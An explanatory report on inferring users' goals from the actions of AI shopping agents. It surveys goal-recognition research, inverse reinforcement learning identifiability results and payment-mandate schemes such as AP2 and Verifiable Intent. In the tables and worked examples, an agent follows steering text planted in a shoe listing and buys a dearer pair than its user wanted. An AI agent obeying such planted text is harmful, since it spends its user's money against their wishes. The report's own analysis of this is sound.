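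Their main test case is a maze in which an actor wants one of three coloured gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key can be used only once. In one example, the actor wants the blue gem and spends its first key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. A person watching would easily see that the actor wanted the blue gem, but the cost-based methods of Ramírez and Geffner and their successors assume that the goal is always achievable, so they have no good way to interpret a dead end.

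Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the actor as a planner with limited patience:

1. The actor looks ahead for a route to its goal, but gives up after a random amount of searching.
2. It follows the most promising partial plan it has found.
3. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it plans again from where it is.

The observer's program keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan that such an actor might have made. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, drops the unlikely ones, and extends the remaining plans only as far as needed. This takes much less computation than solving the whole maze for every goal in advance. In the gem maze, the program took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard method based on the Boltzmann rule.

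In a pilot study, eight people judged the actor's goal along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann method, even though the researchers had given that method advance access to the paths. The Boltzmann method did poorly when the actor backtracked. It could treat both a step and its reversal as random slips, so it kept favouring the wrong gem after the actor had turned round to fetch another key.

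The gain in accuracy is more mixed. A quarter of the way along a path in the gem maze, the new method ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann method with advance access. By three-quarters of the way, the Boltzmann method led by 80% to 74%. It was ahead throughout in another domain, where an intruder had 20 possible attacks on a set of computers. But no real observer has advance access, and without it the Boltzmann method did no better than guessing in either domain. Overall, modelling bad planning made inference practical in large problems and much more human-like when plans went wrong.

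The method still depends on having roughly the right model of the actor. When the actor spelled words with lettered blocks, accuracy was 87% if the program assumed the same rule of thumb that the actor used to judge its progress, and 43% if the actor used a cruder rule than the program assumed. This kind of mismatch between how an observer assumes an actor chooses and how it really chooses is called misspecification. The cruder rule also made the actor's behaviour more erratic, which would have made it harder for any observer to interpret. Recordings of five real people gave more encouraging results, with 79% accuracy in the gem maze and 73% with the blocks, although nobody knew how those people planned.

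A model that allows for short-sighted planning is attractive to a bank because agents also fail to reach their goals. Suppose Ana's agent buys a non-refundable train ticket for a walking weekend, then finds that every room is taken, and stops. No further action can make the trip happen, but the model can still identify the weekend as the goal. To do so, it needs a record of the failed room search, which her bank account doesn't show. Like the earlier methods, it also needs a list of candidate goals, which contained between three and 20 goals in these tests.

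### Putting the goal into words

A language model can infer a goal without a list of candidates by reading a log of someone's activity and writing the goal as a sentence. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google, 2025) measured how well this works, using recordings that other teams had collected to train computer-using agents. In each recording, a person carried out a task, such as finding a highly rated activity in London that lasts no more than an hour, while software saved every screen and click. Berkovitch and colleagues gave a model the recording and asked it to identify the task.

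Two language-technology specialists who had not seen the datasets before each wrote goals for 50 recordings of website use and 50 of Android phone use. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, did the same for larger samples, and human judges graded the answers.

| | Web: full match | Web: partial | Web: none | Android: full match | Android: partial | Android: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
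| People | 80% | 13% | 7% | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 20% | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 14% | 59% | 19% | 22% |

The marking uses a strict definition, under which one description satisfies another if every reasonable way of carrying out the first would also carry out the second. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the reverse. Two descriptions match fully if each satisfies the other, and partially if only one does. Whether they match does not depend only on what happened on the day. Booking the cheapest flight to London does not satisfy "book a flight under $500", even if the cheapest flight today costs $450, because fares change.

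Most of the ambiguity is about how specific the original wish was. If a recording ends with a table booked at a sushi restaurant, the user may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi, or anywhere to eat nearby. All three wishes lead to the same clicks. GPT-4 often described the goal too generally, while Gemini was often too specific. Both sometimes included details the user could not have known at the start, such as the title of an article that appeared only in the search results.

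People made a different kind of mistake. In one recording, a user reserved a truck, and both specialists wrote that the user wanted the cheapest one. It was the cheapest, but it was also the only one with 12-inch wheels, which the task required. The user's clicks didn't show this, so the specialists assumed the more common reason. People also struggled with shopping tasks. When the task was to buy the cheapest item or the first result, they had trouble seeing why the user had picked that item. Ana's bank has to answer a similar question, but these observers could see the screens.

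Agreement between observers is a poor guide to accuracy. On the Android recordings, the two specialists' descriptions fully matched each other 94% of the time but matched the original task only 76% of the time. Often the phone was already in the state the user wanted. If a user went to turn on the Wi-Fi and found it already on, the recording would show only a visit to the settings page, and both observers would reasonably conclude that the user had wanted to see the settings. For the same reason, a panel of bank staff could agree unanimously about a disputed purchase and still be wrong.

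Much stronger models have come out since 2024, so the 58% and 59% don't show what current models can do. The human figures should stay relevant for longer, because part of the shortfall comes from information missing from the recordings. A better model might beat the specialists by knowing how often people ask for particular wheel sizes, but that advantage would come from a better prior, not from any extra information in the truck recording.

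### Later systems

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, September 2025) got better results from small models by splitting the job in two. A first model summarises each step of the recording, using the steps before and after it for context. It lists what is on the screen and what the user did, and puts any guesses about the user's purpose in a separate field, which the system discards. A second model then reads the summaries and writes the goal. The original tasks contained details that were missing from the summaries, and a model trained to reproduce them also learned to make things up, so the researchers removed those details from the training examples.

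To score the results, Cohen and colleagues broke each description into separate facts, such as "a flight", "to Los Angeles" and "on Friday". Precision is the share of the model's facts that belong to the true goal, recall is the share of the true goal's facts that the model found, and F1 combines the two. On web tasks, a small Gemini model scored an F1 of 0.752 with the new method and 0.659 when it reasoned through the whole recording at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730. The small model's improvement with the new method is a firmer result than its slim lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro, because repeated scoring of the same answers varied by about 0.016 and the two were level on Android tasks.

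The summaries missed 16% of the facts in the true goals, and the second model dropped 18% of the rest. Better engineering could recover much of this information, but not a motive that the recording doesn't reveal. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who may have picked a flight for its price or for its departure time. They suggest treating the rate at which people agree with each other, about 80%, as a practical ceiling.

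The method is meant for phones, where a small model can run without sending private screen contents to a data centre. *Small models, big results* (Cohen and Halpern, 2026) describes the purpose as anticipating what the user needs next. A wrong guess produces an unwanted suggestion, which the user can ignore. A wrong guess by a bank can block a payment or leave a customer with a loss, so the same error rate would be much harder to accept.

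Results from 2026 vary widely, largely because the researchers measured different things. In *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows*, Verma and Counts (2026) at Microsoft gave GPT-4o only the text of the clicks and typing from 2,022 web tasks, without the screens. When they compared each of its descriptions with all the original tasks, the correct task was the closest match 86% of the time. This is easier than a full match, because a description can omit details and still be closest to the correct task. In one case, the model described a Walgreens shopping list with personal care items but left out that the user had to add four of them. The wrong answers in such a test are also mostly different errands, whereas Ana's two possible goals belong to the same errand.

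*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic data. A phone manufacturer recorded 90 people using their own phones over two months in 2024 and asked them to state their intention when they switched apps. The models had to divide the stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. The researchers scored the descriptions by similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical. The general-purpose models, all older ones, scored between 0.11 and 0.32. The best model the researchers trained for the task reached 0.50, although it divided the stream correctly every time. So a system can group a person's actions correctly and still have trouble describing the intention behind them.

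Knowing more about a person may help in inferring their intent more than watching their actions more closely. *GUIDE* (2026) tested how well eight models could predict what help users needed, based on 67.5 hours of recordings of novices thinking aloud while using software such as Photoshop. The best accuracy was 55.0%, and information about the user raised results by up to 50.2 percentage points. Predicting what help someone needs is a different task from naming their goal, but the effect resembles that of the prior in Ana's case, where knowing what customers usually want moved the answer from 0.88 to 0.65.

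### Recordings in which nothing went wrong

Nearly all this work on recordings assumes that the user achieved what they set out to do, which a bank cannot assume. Berkovitch and colleagues made this assumption, and marked a description as wrong if the recording did not fulfil it. They also checked the examples for the human-marked tests and removed the faulty ones, about 5% of the web recordings and 17% of the Android ones. Some of the web recordings had display problems, but the Android ones were removed mainly because the user had not completed the task. Removing faulty recordings was sensible for the research, but a bank needs to handle such cases because they are the ones that customers dispute.

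The assumption persists in newer work. *TeleTune* (2026), which uses activity logs to improve agents' skills, instructs a language model to reconstruct the "most specific plausible user goal" behind a successful session and to keep details such as product names. That is reasonable when the session did succeed. If a bank gave a model the same instruction and the log of Ana's purchase, the model would probably answer that she wanted that particular pair of shoes at £115. It would be treating every choice the agent made as something Ana had asked for, and her complaint would look unfounded before anyone had considered it.

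## The view that actions alone cannot identify intent

An observer's inference from Ana's £115 purchase depends on what it assumes about her agent. Sceptics see this as a general problem. An intent is identifiable if the available evidence fits no other intent. They argue that actions alone never meet this standard, because any inference about a goal relies on an assumption about the actor that the actions can't confirm.

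The case for this view comes mainly from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which expresses goals by assigning higher numbers to better outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error which behaviour produces the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from the behaviour. "Behaviour" usually means a policy, a rule for what the actor would do in every situation it could face. An observer who knows the whole policy knows far more than a bank that sees only payments, so the bank can't infer anything that this observer can't.

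### Many rewards for one behaviour

This problem has been known since inverse reinforcement learning began. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and pointed out that the set is large, which they called degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, but that is a rule of thumb, and the behaviour fits the rejected reward functions just as well.

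Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the ambiguity into a harmless kind and a removable kind. The harmless kind, which they call representational, is mostly a matter of units. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change what the actor would do. They also count the all-zero reward function as representational. It fits every policy because it makes all behaviour equally good.

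The removable kind, which they call experimental, arises when one environment doesn't let the actor show what it wants. In their example, an actor on a grid always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. The moves fit both explanations, but the observer can tell the two apart by moving the walls. In one new layout, the actor's route shows that y has value. In another, the actor prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

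If an experimenter could build any environment at all, a handful would be enough:

1. Make the actor choose between situations in pairs, with many pairs in each experiment, and keep the winners. Each round halves the candidates for the best situation. Do the same to find the worst.
2. For every other situation, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the actor is indifferent, which gives that situation's place on the scale.

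With 1,000 situations, this method takes about ten experiments to find the best, ten to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within 1% of the scale. By contrast, when Amin and Singh simulated an actor in a single maze with rewards of up to 10, the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous for others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer chose the next environment based on what it was still unsure about, and needed significantly fewer demonstrations. A shopping platform could do something similar by varying prices or the order of its listings, but Ana's bank could not,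 because it has no say in where her agent shops.

All these methods also need an actor whose choices follow its rewards in a known way. Amin and Singh's actor never makes a mistake.

### Any goal fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know how good the actor is at getting what it wants. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is the reward function R. The other is the planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, with all its errors and habits. If the policy is π, then

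p(R) = π

In Ana's case, R is what she wanted. The planner, p, is everything between her wish and the payment, including the words she chose, how the agent interpreted them and any influence a seller had. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R, like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to name them.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. It also shows that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. The first part can be proved in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

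Suppose Ana's agent buys shoes for £115 when a £70 pair is available, and a jacket for £60 when a £110 one is available. Ana wanted the cheaper item both times, but text in the shoe listing steered the agent to the more expensive pair. The table gives this explanation and four others. In each row, applying the planner to the rewards produces the same two purchases.

| Explanation | Reward for shoes at £70 / £115 | Reward for jacket at £60 / £110 | Planner |
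|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher reward, but takes the dearer item if the listing contains steering text |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Buys the £115 shoes and the £60 jacket whatever the rewards |
| Perfect | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Always picks the higher reward |
| Perverse | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Always picks the lower reward |
| Opposite of true | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lower reward, but takes the dearer item if the listing contains steering text |

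The indifferent, perfect and perverse rows are the three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. An observer can construct them for any policy without understanding the actor. In the indifferent pair, the actor wants nothing and the planner contains the whole policy. In the perfect pair, the actor always wants exactly what it does. The perverse pair reverses both signs of the perfect pair, so the actor wants the opposite of everything it does and always fails to get it.

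The last row reverses the true explanation in the same way, so that Ana wanted the more expensive item both times and her agent works against her. Every explanation of someone's behaviour has a counterpart in which they wanted the opposite, and no observation can distinguish the two.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help. Amin and Singh's experimenter could remove ambiguity by changing the environment, but Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that their observer knows the policy perfectly. The observer could therefore predict every future purchase and would learn nothing from seeing one. If Ana's agent bought a rucksack next, each row of the table would need one more entry.

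They also consider an observer that must still act for the person and wants to limit the damage. Regret is how much worse an action turns out, by the person's true reward function, than the best action would have. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose a shop must either keep Ana's order or cancel it, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 whichever she prefers, and favouring either option raises the average if she prefers the other.

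This is a limit on guarantees. A shop can live without protection against every conceivable customer if it is right about most of them, but to know that it is right about most of them, it has to know which explanations are common. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the behaviour under each goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that as a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. Goal recognition and inverse planning supply it by assumption.

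### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the perverse shopper under the most general measure of simplicity they know, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

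A short program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to as simple as a fitting pair can be. The opposite pair adds only two minus signs to the original, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

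The true explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones. In the table, it needs a clause about steering text, whereas the perfect planner has no exceptions. A true account of a real person would need an enormous number of these. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

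This last step is a conjecture and is weaker than the others. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the true explanation was the shortest program. The paper excludes such languages as unreasonable, which is fair, though nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable one. Even without the conjecture, the opposite pair is still as simple as the true one.

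The simplest explanation that makes any sense to a person is that the agent perfectly carries out the customer's wishes. This explanation is dangerous for a bank because it implies that every purchase the agent makes is exactly what the customer wanted.

### What a correct model of choice would reveal

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains when the observer knows how the actor chooses, under the three standard models of choice. An optimal actor always takes a best action. A Boltzmann actor is noisily rational, as in inverse planning. A maximum-entropy actor seeks reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping its choices varied.

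Under Boltzmann and maximum-entropy choice, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour only if they differ in two ways. The first is potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the actor takes action a in situation s and ends up in s′, Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. The extra terms work like a deposit that the actor receives on entering a situation and returns on leaving. Over a whole course of action, they cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so they can't affect any choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a result of this kind for entropy-based choice beyond finite environments.

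The second difference is in how an action's value is spread over its possible outcomes. Suppose Ana uses a courier that is on time nine times in ten. She may value a delivery at 10 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, or she may value it at 9 either way. Both valuations average 9 and lead to the same choices.

These ambiguities do no harm as long as nothing changes, because all the remaining reward functions rank every policy in the same order. An optimal actor reveals much less, because its behaviour shows only which actions are best. If an agent that never errs always buys the £115 pair, a shop cannot tell whether Ana would prefer the £70 pair or a £95 pair when the £115 one is out of stock. An agent that occasionally errs would reveal her preference, because it would buy her second choice by mistake more often than her third.

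This becomes a problem when conditions change. If the courier's on-time rate drops to one in two, a delivery is worth 5 to the first Ana and 9 to the second, and the shop can't tell from her past orders which she is. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function inferred with any of the three models may fail after a change in what actions lead to or in how much future rewards count. Even a tiny change can produce the largest error their measure allows.

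### How wrong the model of choice may be

Real actors fit none of these models exactly, so Skalse and Abate also worked out which mistakes about the actor an observer can tolerate. The answer depends on whether the observer needs only the actions that are best for the person or the full ranking of policies.

| Observer's model | Mistakes that still leave the best actions right | Mistakes that still leave the full ranking right |
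|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is usually out of reach even with a correct model |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the actor takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

The Boltzmann entry for best actions supports the optimists. An observer can misjudge how careful an agent is (β), and even the pattern of its mistakes, and still identify the best actions, provided that the agent chooses correctly more often than it makes any particular mistake. A wrong β still matters when the observer has seen only a few purchases. But an agent that usually spends up to the limit fails the condition on mistakes when the customer wants something cheap, because its most frequent choice is then the wrong one.

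A mistake about the actor's situation is harder to tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) showed that all three models can go wrong if the observer mistakes the discount factor or what the actions lead to. Skalse and Abate thought a small mistake would presumably do little damage, but the 2024 paper proves that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between reward functions from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that acting on one does almost as well as possible by the standard of the other. If the observer makes even a slight mistake about either matter, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

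A further theorem covers small errors in the observed behaviour. It shows that two almost identical policies can come from opposite reward functions. The proof uses actors who are nearly indifferent between their options, such as a shopper who would take the £115 pair 50.1% of the time and the £70 pair 49.9%. A slight miscount would reverse the inferred preference. The practical threat looks smaller here, because such a shopper loses very little from the mistake, and Skalse and Abate expect reward functions of this kind to be unlikely.

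### When the observer is wrong about the options

An observer can have the right model of how an actor chooses and still be wrong about which options the actor was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet in flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

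The same error can occur with Ana's purchase. When her agent bought the better pair, the shop raised its probability that she wanted that pair from 20% to 65%, because it assumed the agent had passed over the £70 pair. But if the £70 pair was on the third page of results and the agent read only the first, where the £115 pair was the only one within her limit, the agent would have bought the £115 pair whichever of the two goals she had, so the probability should have stayed at 20%.

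An observer can even infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the agent saw two pairs, at £115 and £119, and bought the cheaper one because Ana wanted to save money. An observer who believes the options were £70, £90 and £115 will think the agent chose the most expensive pair.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulation. A simulated human chose a route through a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the human's preferences from that route while assuming the human had a different set of routes to choose from. The errors fell into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and which contained the best route. In every class, the typical error did not change what the robot then did. The average loss was about 0.2 or less in four classes and 2.1 in the other, with a worst case of 24.7. In that class, as in Ana's £115 and £119 example, the best option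 is one that only the observer thinks was available, and the actor had options that the observer doesn't know about. The robot could then conclude that the human liked lava and long routes.

They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because extra options tend to be harmless if the actor really could have taken the best one. But that advice wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot went wrong by including a packet the shopper never noticed. A shop can estimate the options better by checking its server log, but a bank sees no listings and can only guess.

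### What people share, and what a bank needs

People often infer one another's wishes correctly, even though the theorems apply to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves and answer that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They argue that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They present this as grounds for hope, since a few such assumptions might be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

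This reply lets a bank ignore the stranger rows in the table, in which Ana's agent works against her on principle or she wants nothing. It helps less with the perfect row, which is an ordinary explanation and sometimes the right one. Shared assumptions can also mislead everyone who holds them, as they did the two specialists who agreed about the Android recordings more often than they were right. People also learned their assumptions by living among other people. Someone who sees a friend pay £115 has a fair idea of how friends shop, but may have no idea how a particular agent treats a price limit.

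A more practical reply is that settling a dispute doesn't require a whole reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that both still count identification among their basic problems. Yet they also report that researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A better route helps a driver even if the system is wrong about whether they care about hills or scenery, but Ana's dispute depends on which of two things she wanted. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that leads to roughly the same behaviour, not the exact reward, and even this is sometimes impossible to recover from a single observed pair of strategies.

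Other recent work replaces the model of how an actor chooses with a weaker assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper bound on how far each actor falls short of the best. Each actor's behavior then rules out some reward functions, and the set that remains can only shrink as more actors are added. Suppose d is how much more Ana values the £115 pair than the £70 pair, on a scale from −1 to 1. One agent buys the £115 pair, and the observer believes that its choices are never more than 0.2 worse for her than the best option, so d is at least −0.2. Another company's agent, given the same task, buys the £70 pair with a bound of 0.1, so d is at most 0.1. Given both bounds, Ana must be nearly indifferent between the two pairs.

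The observer's conclusion now depends on the bounds, as it previously depended on the model of choice. If the first agent spends up to every limit, its choices might leave her 0.8 worse off, and the observer has wrongly excluded the possibility that she strongly preferred the cheap pair. Kim and colleagues state the corresponding condition that the declared bounds must not rule out the true reward. Adding more agents never rules out d = 0, the value at which she doesn't care. The method also needs several actors with the same goal, but Ana sent one agent to buy one pair of shoes.

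A harder test of the practical reply gives the bank only a few possibilities to consider. Ana wanted either the cheapest adequate pair or the better pair, and her agent either chooses well, spends up to the limit, or follows text that steers it towards the more expensive pair.

| Agent's habit | She wanted the cheapest adequate pair | She wanted the better pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | Buys at £70 | Buys at £115 |
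| Spends up to the limit | Buys at £115 | Buys at £115 |
| Follows steering text | Buys at £115 | Buys at £115 |

The purchase at £115 rules out one of the six combinations. The bank now has only five explanations to consider, rather than the infinitely many that the theorems allow, but it still can't tell what she wanted.

Looking at thousands of customers would not help either. Suppose that 60% of agents with a £120 limit buy the £115 pair. Perhaps 60% of customers wanted it and no agent made a mistake. Or perhaps 20% wanted it, and half of the agents working for the other 80% overspent, which also gives 60%. In the first case every customer with the £115 pair has what they wanted, but in the second only one in three does. More purchases of the same kind would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

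An observer could test the explanations with purchases of its own. If it told 100 agents to buy the cheapest adequate pair and about 50 of them bought the £115 pair, it would know that overspending was common and that the second explanation was close to the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't rule out this inference, because the observer chose the goals itself and only has to infer the planner. The observer would have to repeat the test whenever a company updated its agent.

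## The view that users should sign their instructions in advance

Ana's bank still had five possible explanations because its only evidence was a purchase. Payment companies want to give banks better evidence, in the form of a mandate that the user approves before the agent shops.

The best-known scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles. The reasoning is that a language model's output is ambiguous and partly random, so a payment should rest on proof of what the user approved rather than an interpretation of what the agent did. Mastercard's *The race for intent* describes the same shift, from authorisation that others infer at the moment of payment to authorisation the user specifies beforehand.

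A mandate records what an agent may do or what the user has approved. To sign it, a device combines the text with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed it. If someone changes even one character after signing, the check fails.

### A purchase under AP2

AP2 divides the work among five roles, though one company may play several of them:

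- The shopping agent finds the goods and makes the purchase.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the terms and records their consent. It has to run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.

There are two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed mandate approves a specific basket at a specific price.

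Suppose Ana asks for trail shoes under £120 and goes to bed. AP2 calls this a "human not present" purchase, and it works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows Ana the drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
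3. The agent finds some shoes and fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. Each includes a hash of the shop's record, a short code calculated from the text, which ties the mandate to that basket and no other.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against Ana's limits and issues a token that the shop can use to collect the money.
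6. The shop checks the basket against Ana's limits and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor makes its own check, and it and the shop send back signed receipts.

If Ana stays at her phone, the agent fills the basket first and she approves the closed mandates herself. If she is away and the shop can't tell whether the basket meets one of her limits, the shop returns an error, and the agent can then bring her back to approve the basket.

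AP2's standard limits are simple. The *Payment Mandate* lets the user set a range of amounts, a list of payees, a list of payment methods and a range of dates. For repeat purchases, the user can also set how often the agent may buy and how much it may spend in total. The *Checkout Mandate* lets the user set a list of shops and a list of acceptable items, which the shop matches by product number.

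Product numbers make the check reliable, but Ana's agent can't use them to specify "trail shoes" in general. It has to list the pairs it considers acceptable or leave the items unrestricted. If it lists them, Ana signs that list rather than her own five words. AP2 lets developers decide how an agent turns the words into a list. An agent that put a road shoe on the list by mistake could then buy it, and the shop's check wouldn't catch the mistake. Ana can read the list before she approves it, which protects her well if it contains two pairs but much less well if it contains forty.

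The signature may not be Ana's either. In one version of the scheme, her device signs with a credential from a body that shops and banks already trust. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the terms and then signs with its own key, which proves only that the provider vouched for her approval. If she later says she never saw the terms, the main evidence against her comes from a company that may have made the mistake.

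### The earlier names

Accounts of AP2 from 2025 describe three mandates, for intent, cart and payment. The 2026 version rearranges them roughly as follows.

| 2025 name | Purpose | 2026 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Sets out what the user wants and on what conditions | Open checkout mandate, with the spending limits in the open payment mandate |
| Cart mandate | Fixes the contents and price of a basket, with the shop's signature | The shop's signed record, which the closed checkout mandate approves |
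| Payment mandate | Authorises payment for that basket | Closed payment mandate |

The change lost part of the user's wish. The 2025 version of AP2 illustrated the intent mandate with the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The example named no shops or products and added only an expiry time and a requirement that the shoes be refundable. The sample basket held a pair called Cool Shoes Max for $120. An ordinary program cannot check whether shoes are cool, but a person settling a dispute could at least compare them with the user's sentence.

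The 2026 version requires every check to run in ordinary code, and its sample checkout mandate replaces the sentence with a product number. A shop can verify the number with certainty, but someone reading it later learns less about what the customer wanted.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026 Mastercard published a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. AP2 governs how the parties create and share the user's authorisation, and Verifiable Intent governs how they prove it to one another, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in.

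Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the scheme links identity, intent and action in a single record. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), has a layer for each.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
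| Intent | The user's device | Either the final basket and payment, or limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a final basket, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| Action | The agent | The final basket and payment | About five minutes |

Each layer contains the public key needed to check the next one, so a bank can trace the agent's payment back to the user's approval, and from there to the cardholder.

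The action layer exists only in autonomous mode, where the user sets limits and the agent chooses what to buy. In immediate mode, the user approves the final basket and the agent just passes on the approval. Mastercard's example of immediate mode is an order for three particular tennis balls at $5.99.

The types of limit closely match those in AP2. Borthwick's proposal for extending the scheme lists shops and items for the checkout, and payees, amounts, budgets and repeat purchases for the payment, along with a reference that ties a payment to its checkout.

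The specification separates limits that a machine can enforce, such as the amount and the shop, from descriptive details such as brand, colour and size, which it treats as background. An agent that bought Ana's shoes in the wrong size could therefore pass the checks, and the Merchant Risk Council expects disputes over wrong sizes. A product number that includes the size, like the one for a gold trainer in AP2's sample mandate, can allow the checks to catch this error.

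Verifiable Intent also limits what each party sees. The agent sends the payment details to the card network and the basket to the shop, so Ana's bank may receive proof that she authorised the payment without a list of what she bought. Both messages carry the same code, so anyone who obtains both can match them in a dispute.

The shop also sees only part of what Ana approved, because AP2 requires the agent to reveal only the parts of an open mandate that the shop needs for its check. If Ana approved 40 pairs, the shop can confirm that the pair in the basket was one of them without learning what the other 39 were. The trusted surface may even add dummy entries so that the shop can't tell how many pairs she approved. This protects Ana's privacy, but it also hides the alternatives she was willing to accept, which an observer would want to know before inferring anything from the agent's choice.

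### From company schemes to a common standard

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance when it released the 2026 version, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new working group on how agents prove who they are and whom they act for, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. An existing payments group, with chairs from Visa and Mastercard, is writing the specifications for purchases.

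FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further, so the details may change. For now, it matters more that the rival card networks are involved, because a mandate is useful only if the shop, the wallet and the bank can all read it.

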